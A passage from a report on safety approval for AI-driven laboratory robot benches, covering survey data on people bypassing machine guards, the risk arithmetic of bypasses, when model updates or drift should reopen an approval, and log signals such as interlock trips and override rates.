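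The survey asked which safeguards people bypass and when:

| Safeguard | Respondents who said people bypass it often or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light curtains | 14.9% |

| Task | Respondents who named it as a common occasion |
|---|---|
| Finding and clearing faults | 63.3% |
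| Set-up and adjustment | 52.1% |
| Repair | 51.1% |

These are estimates from people who chose to answer a questionnaire, not results of machine inspections. But the pattern makes sense, because someone clearing a fault needs to see the machine move, and the guard stops it. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gave the same explanation a decade earlier, reporting that many machines have no safe mode for set-up or troubleshooting. An installer can add such a mode, with reduced speed and an enabling switch.

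Half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% reported an accident from a bypassed safeguard, compared with 17.9% where managers did not. Managers' tolerance may not explain the whole difference, since small firms both tolerate bypassing more and have more of it. Manufacturers also set a poor example, as 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff bypass safeguards during installation or servicing.

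Bypassing may have become less common. An earlier German report, which DGUV describes, consulted about 1,000 experts and put the share of affected machines at 37% or more in 2006. The two surveys asked different groups of people, so the lower figure in the later one suggests a decline but does not establish it. Most respondents to the later survey also thought that bypassing had declined.

### What a bypass does to the risk

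In the previous section's example, a bench with an interlock and a model that avoids 80% of hazards had 0.436 harmful events a year. If someone bypasses the interlock permanently, that bench has 4. If this happened on one bench in ten, the average across all of them would be:

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.436 ≈ 0.79 events a year

Fitting every bench with an interlock ten times more reliable would lower the average only to about 0.76, while preventing the bypasses would bring it back to 0.436.

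Frequent checks limit how long a bypass lasts. If people bypass a switch r times a year and leave it that way until the next check, and checks come T years apart, the switch is out of action for a share of the time equal to roughly:

r × T / 2

With two bypasses a year, the switch is bypassed about 8% of the time if it is checked monthly, about 2% if weekly and about 0.3% if daily. Opening the door once each morning while the arm makes a slow test movement takes less than a minute. Between checks, software can look for signs of a bypass. If the log shows that someone restocked the vials but the door never opened, the switch is probably no longer attached to the door. In the German survey, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as controls that detect a bypass, as a particularly useful measure, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment from management.

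The model's quality also affects how long the guards remain effective. If an agent drops a vial twice a day, a technician has to go to the door each time, and each visit is a chance to bypass the door's safety switch. Making the agent more reliable at ordinary work can therefore protect people even if it gets no better at noticing hazards.

### Changes that reopen the approval

A software update can change an agent overnight, whereas physical guards wear out or lose their switches gradually. The approver should therefore list in advance which changes suspend the approval and which tests restore it.

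| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | The agent's record on hazards that only it can catch | Repeated runs on those hazards |
| New tool or driver | The list of routes to the hardware, and the safety of commands in combination | Attempts to reach each device; forbidden commands, singly and in pairs |
| New task or chemical | The hazard list and the limits for each vial | Review of the list; commands around each new limit |
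| New floor layout | Safe distances, the camera's view and the view from the reset button | Stopping distance; runs with the camera in its new position |
| Higher limit | Every control that assumed the old limit | Commands around the new limit; a search for stored approvals |

A new model version doesn't change the thermal fuse or the door switch, so the laboratory needn't retest them unless the update also changed their wiring or software. If a bench relies mostly on the model for safety, the laboratory has to repeat nearly all the testing with each version. The installer should lock the model version where the supplier allows it. Otherwise the supplier can change the agent without anyone in the laboratory knowing that the approval has lapsed. CISA recommends that buyers require suppliers to disclose when they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions.

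European law sets a much higher threshold. The European Union counts a change made "by physical or digital means" as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. An update that made the agent worse at reading solvent labels might well increase the risk without meeting this definition. A laboratory should therefore reopen its own approval for changes that do not meet the legal definition.

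An approval should also expire even if nothing has visibly changed. CISA and its partners warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the data it receives no longer resemble its training data. New glassware, a different supplier's labels or a dimmer lamp could cause drift at the bench. Rerunning a fixed set of test scenes every month would reveal it.

### Signs of trouble between approvals

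The logs can give warning before anyone gets hurt. Three figures are worth plotting every week: how often the interlocks trip, how often people override a refusal, and how long they take to approve a request. The first two should be rates per hour of operation or per thousand commands.

Monthly trip counts vary by chance. If the door interlock usually stops the arm four times a month and the trips are independent, a month with ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. After such a month, someone should find out why people keep opening the door, since each person it interrupted had a reason to want the switch gone. A month with no trips would also be unusual, with a probability of about 2%, and may mean that the work has improved or that someone has already bypassed the switch.

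Overrides may be rising because the limits are too strict for the work or because people have stopped believing the refusals. Reading a sample of the overridden requests usually shows which. If the limits are too strict, an engineer should revise them after a review. If most of the overridden requests were harmless, people are learning to ignore the gate because it refuses requests it should allow.

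Approval times are the easiest to interpret. A request that names the vial, the temperature and the solvent's boiling point is about 15 words long and takes roughly four seconds to read. If the typical approval takes two seconds, operators are not reading the requests, and the person approving the installation should not count human approval as protection until that changes. Fixed limits for routine requests will probably help more than reminding operators to read carefully.
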